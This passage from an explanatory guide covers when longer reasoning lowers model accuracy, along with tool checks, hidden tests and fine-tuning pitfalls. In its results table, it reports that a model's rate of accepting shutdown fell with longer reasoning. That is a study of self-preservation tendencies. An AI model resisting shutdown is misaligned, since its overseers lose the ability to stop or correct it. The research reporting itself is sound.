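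Gema and colleagues looked for such tasks, using nine reasoning models from 2025. In one set of tests, they asked the model for a certain amount of reasoning. In another, they let the model choose the length, collected five answers to each question, and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

| Task | What the model had to do | Where longer reasoning hurt |
|---|---|---|
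| Counting with distractions | Count two objects in a prompt that also contained irrelevant math or Python code | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% with math and about 80% with code |
| Predicting grades | Estimate a student's grade from habits such as study time and sleep | Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini made larger errors when they had no examples |
| Logic grids | Match people with their properties using a list of clues | Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 were less accurate in their longer answers |
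| Safety questions | Answer questions such as whether it would accept being shut down | Claude Sonnet 4's rate of accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47%, but most trends were weak |

The models failed in different ways. Claude models were increasingly distracted by irrelevant details. In some cases, their reasoning included the simple answer partway through and then returned to the distractions. DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop in accuracy when no answer length was set for it. With five math distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest.

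OpenAI's o-series models were better at ignoring distractions but had trouble with questions that resembled famous problems. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models often tried to solve the birthday problem instead, which is the same kind of error as reciting the solution to a well-known riddle after someone has changed it. Adding distractions improved o3's accuracy, probably because they made the famous problem harder to recognize.

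In the task of predicting students' grades, study time was the best predictor. Opus 4 relied on study time when it answered without reasoning, but gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned longer. Adding 8 or 16 examples of students and their grades largely corrected this. Examples can therefore make longer reasoning more reliable by showing the model which information matters.

A model may write a longer answer because it is already confused, so comparing short and long answers doesn't prove that length causes errors. Asking for a set amount of reasoning is a better test. When Gema and colleagues did this, Opus 4 still got worse at counting as the amount increased. But on the logic grids, the decline was less consistent when they set the length, so confusion may explain some of it.

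These tasks also don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers designed them to elicit it. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer.

Nobody seems to have published results on these exact tasks for models released in 2026, but related work suggests that the problem hasn't disappeared. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy commonly rises as reasoning gets longer, peaks and then falls. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates extra reasoning that only wastes time from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Only the second kind makes a model less reliable, since a model that gives the right answer after 20 unnecessary paragraphs is just slow.

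*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) estimated accuracy at successive points in six models' reasoning. Averaged across the benchmarks, the models' final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below their peak. These losses may be somewhat exaggerated, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. For example, if accuracy were constant at 70% and each of 20 independent measurements had a standard error of 3 points, the highest would be about 76% by chance. The paper also found that most later steps didn't change accuracy.

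Heavy copying from the prompt in a model's reasoning can be a sign that its answer is wrong. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3.2 on math problems with very long prompts and measured how much of its reasoning repeated the prompt word for word. When the overlap was below 40%, the model got 55% to 64% of answers right and used about 21,000 tokens. With more overlap, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the reasoning grew to over 58,000 tokens. Harder problems might have caused both the copying and the errors, but a monitor could still use copying to decide which answers to check.

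It is worth testing the same questions at two or three settings before raising a model's reasoning limit. If accuracy levels off, the lowest setting that reaches that level is the best choice. The test should include prompts with irrelevant material and questions that resemble famous problems, because ordinary questions may not reveal a drop in accuracy at higher settings.

Extra reasoning is poorly suited to long exact procedures because small errors can add up over many steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) puts more emphasis on limits to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. Either explanation is a reason to give such procedures to a program, which can reliably repeat the same step thousands of times.

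### Using tools and checks

A tool can do the part of a task that a model does unreliably, and a check can catch the model's mistakes. Rare shift ciphers illustrate both. A model may not decode a 12-place shift reliably, but it can write a short program that does. Even without such a program, someone could encode the model's answer again and compare the result with the encoded message, which would have shown that GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse was wrong.

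Checks are most useful when they bring in new information. In EsoLang-Bench, running GPT-5.4's programs and showing it the results raised its score on Befunge-98 from 2.5% to 11.2% with up to five attempts. Adding a second model to read the results and give advice doubled the number of model calls per attempt but did no better. A second model that doesn't know the language can't add much to an error message and may misread it.

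More feedback helps only if the agent can use it. Sharma and colleagues let agents run their code up to 3, 5, 15 or 30 times per problem, or without limit. Opus 4.6 solved more problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 when it was allowed more runs. Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 hardly improved at all.

In the records of the agents' work, weaker agents often edited the obscure code repeatedly, tried it on one example and submitted it. Successful agents tended to fix the generator and regenerate the code, so a correction could also help with later problems. If an agent has run its code 30 times without building anything it can reuse, more runs probably won't help.

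An agent's own tests can miss the same cases that its program does. A Brainfuck program that adds 2 and 3 correctly may fail on −7 and 12, or when the total is above 255, the largest number a cell can hold. Someone who knows the task should therefore write some of the tests and keep them hidden from the agent. For the accountants, checking that every answer is a number from 1 to 4 would catch formatting errors but not invoices assigned to the wrong quarter.

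If a program can do the whole job, the model may not need to process each case. The accountants' rule fits in a table with 12 rows. The model could write the program, and the accountants could check its results for all 12 months by hand before running it on every invoice. The model would still be useful for reading the date from an untidy invoice, and they could test that step separately.

### Fine-tuning the model

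Fine-tuning is usually the last remedy to try because it requires many correct examples and ongoing maintenance. It makes most sense for a task that is frequent, unlikely to change and hard to turn into a program, such as writing reports in a house style. For facts that change often, retrieval is usually better, since editing a document is easier than retraining a model.

The earlier remedies can also supply training data, since answers that people have checked can become examples and a program that solves part of the task can generate more. The DataAlchemy experiments showed that a few examples of a missing combination of operations can be enough when the model can already perform each operation. It may need many more if the operations are new.

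A model can do well on examples like those used for fine-tuning even if it has learned a rule that is too narrow. Suppose the accountants work for several companies but train a model only on the one whose year starts in May. The model might learn that August is always in the second quarter, rather than how to work out the quarter from the starting month. Testing it on a random sample of that company's invoices wouldn't reveal this. It would be better to train on companies whose years start in February, May and July, then test on one whose year starts in October.

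They should also test the model on companies that use the calendar year. Before fine-tuning, it may have assumed every company's year began in January. Afterwards, it could make the opposite mistake on ordinary invoices it used to get right.
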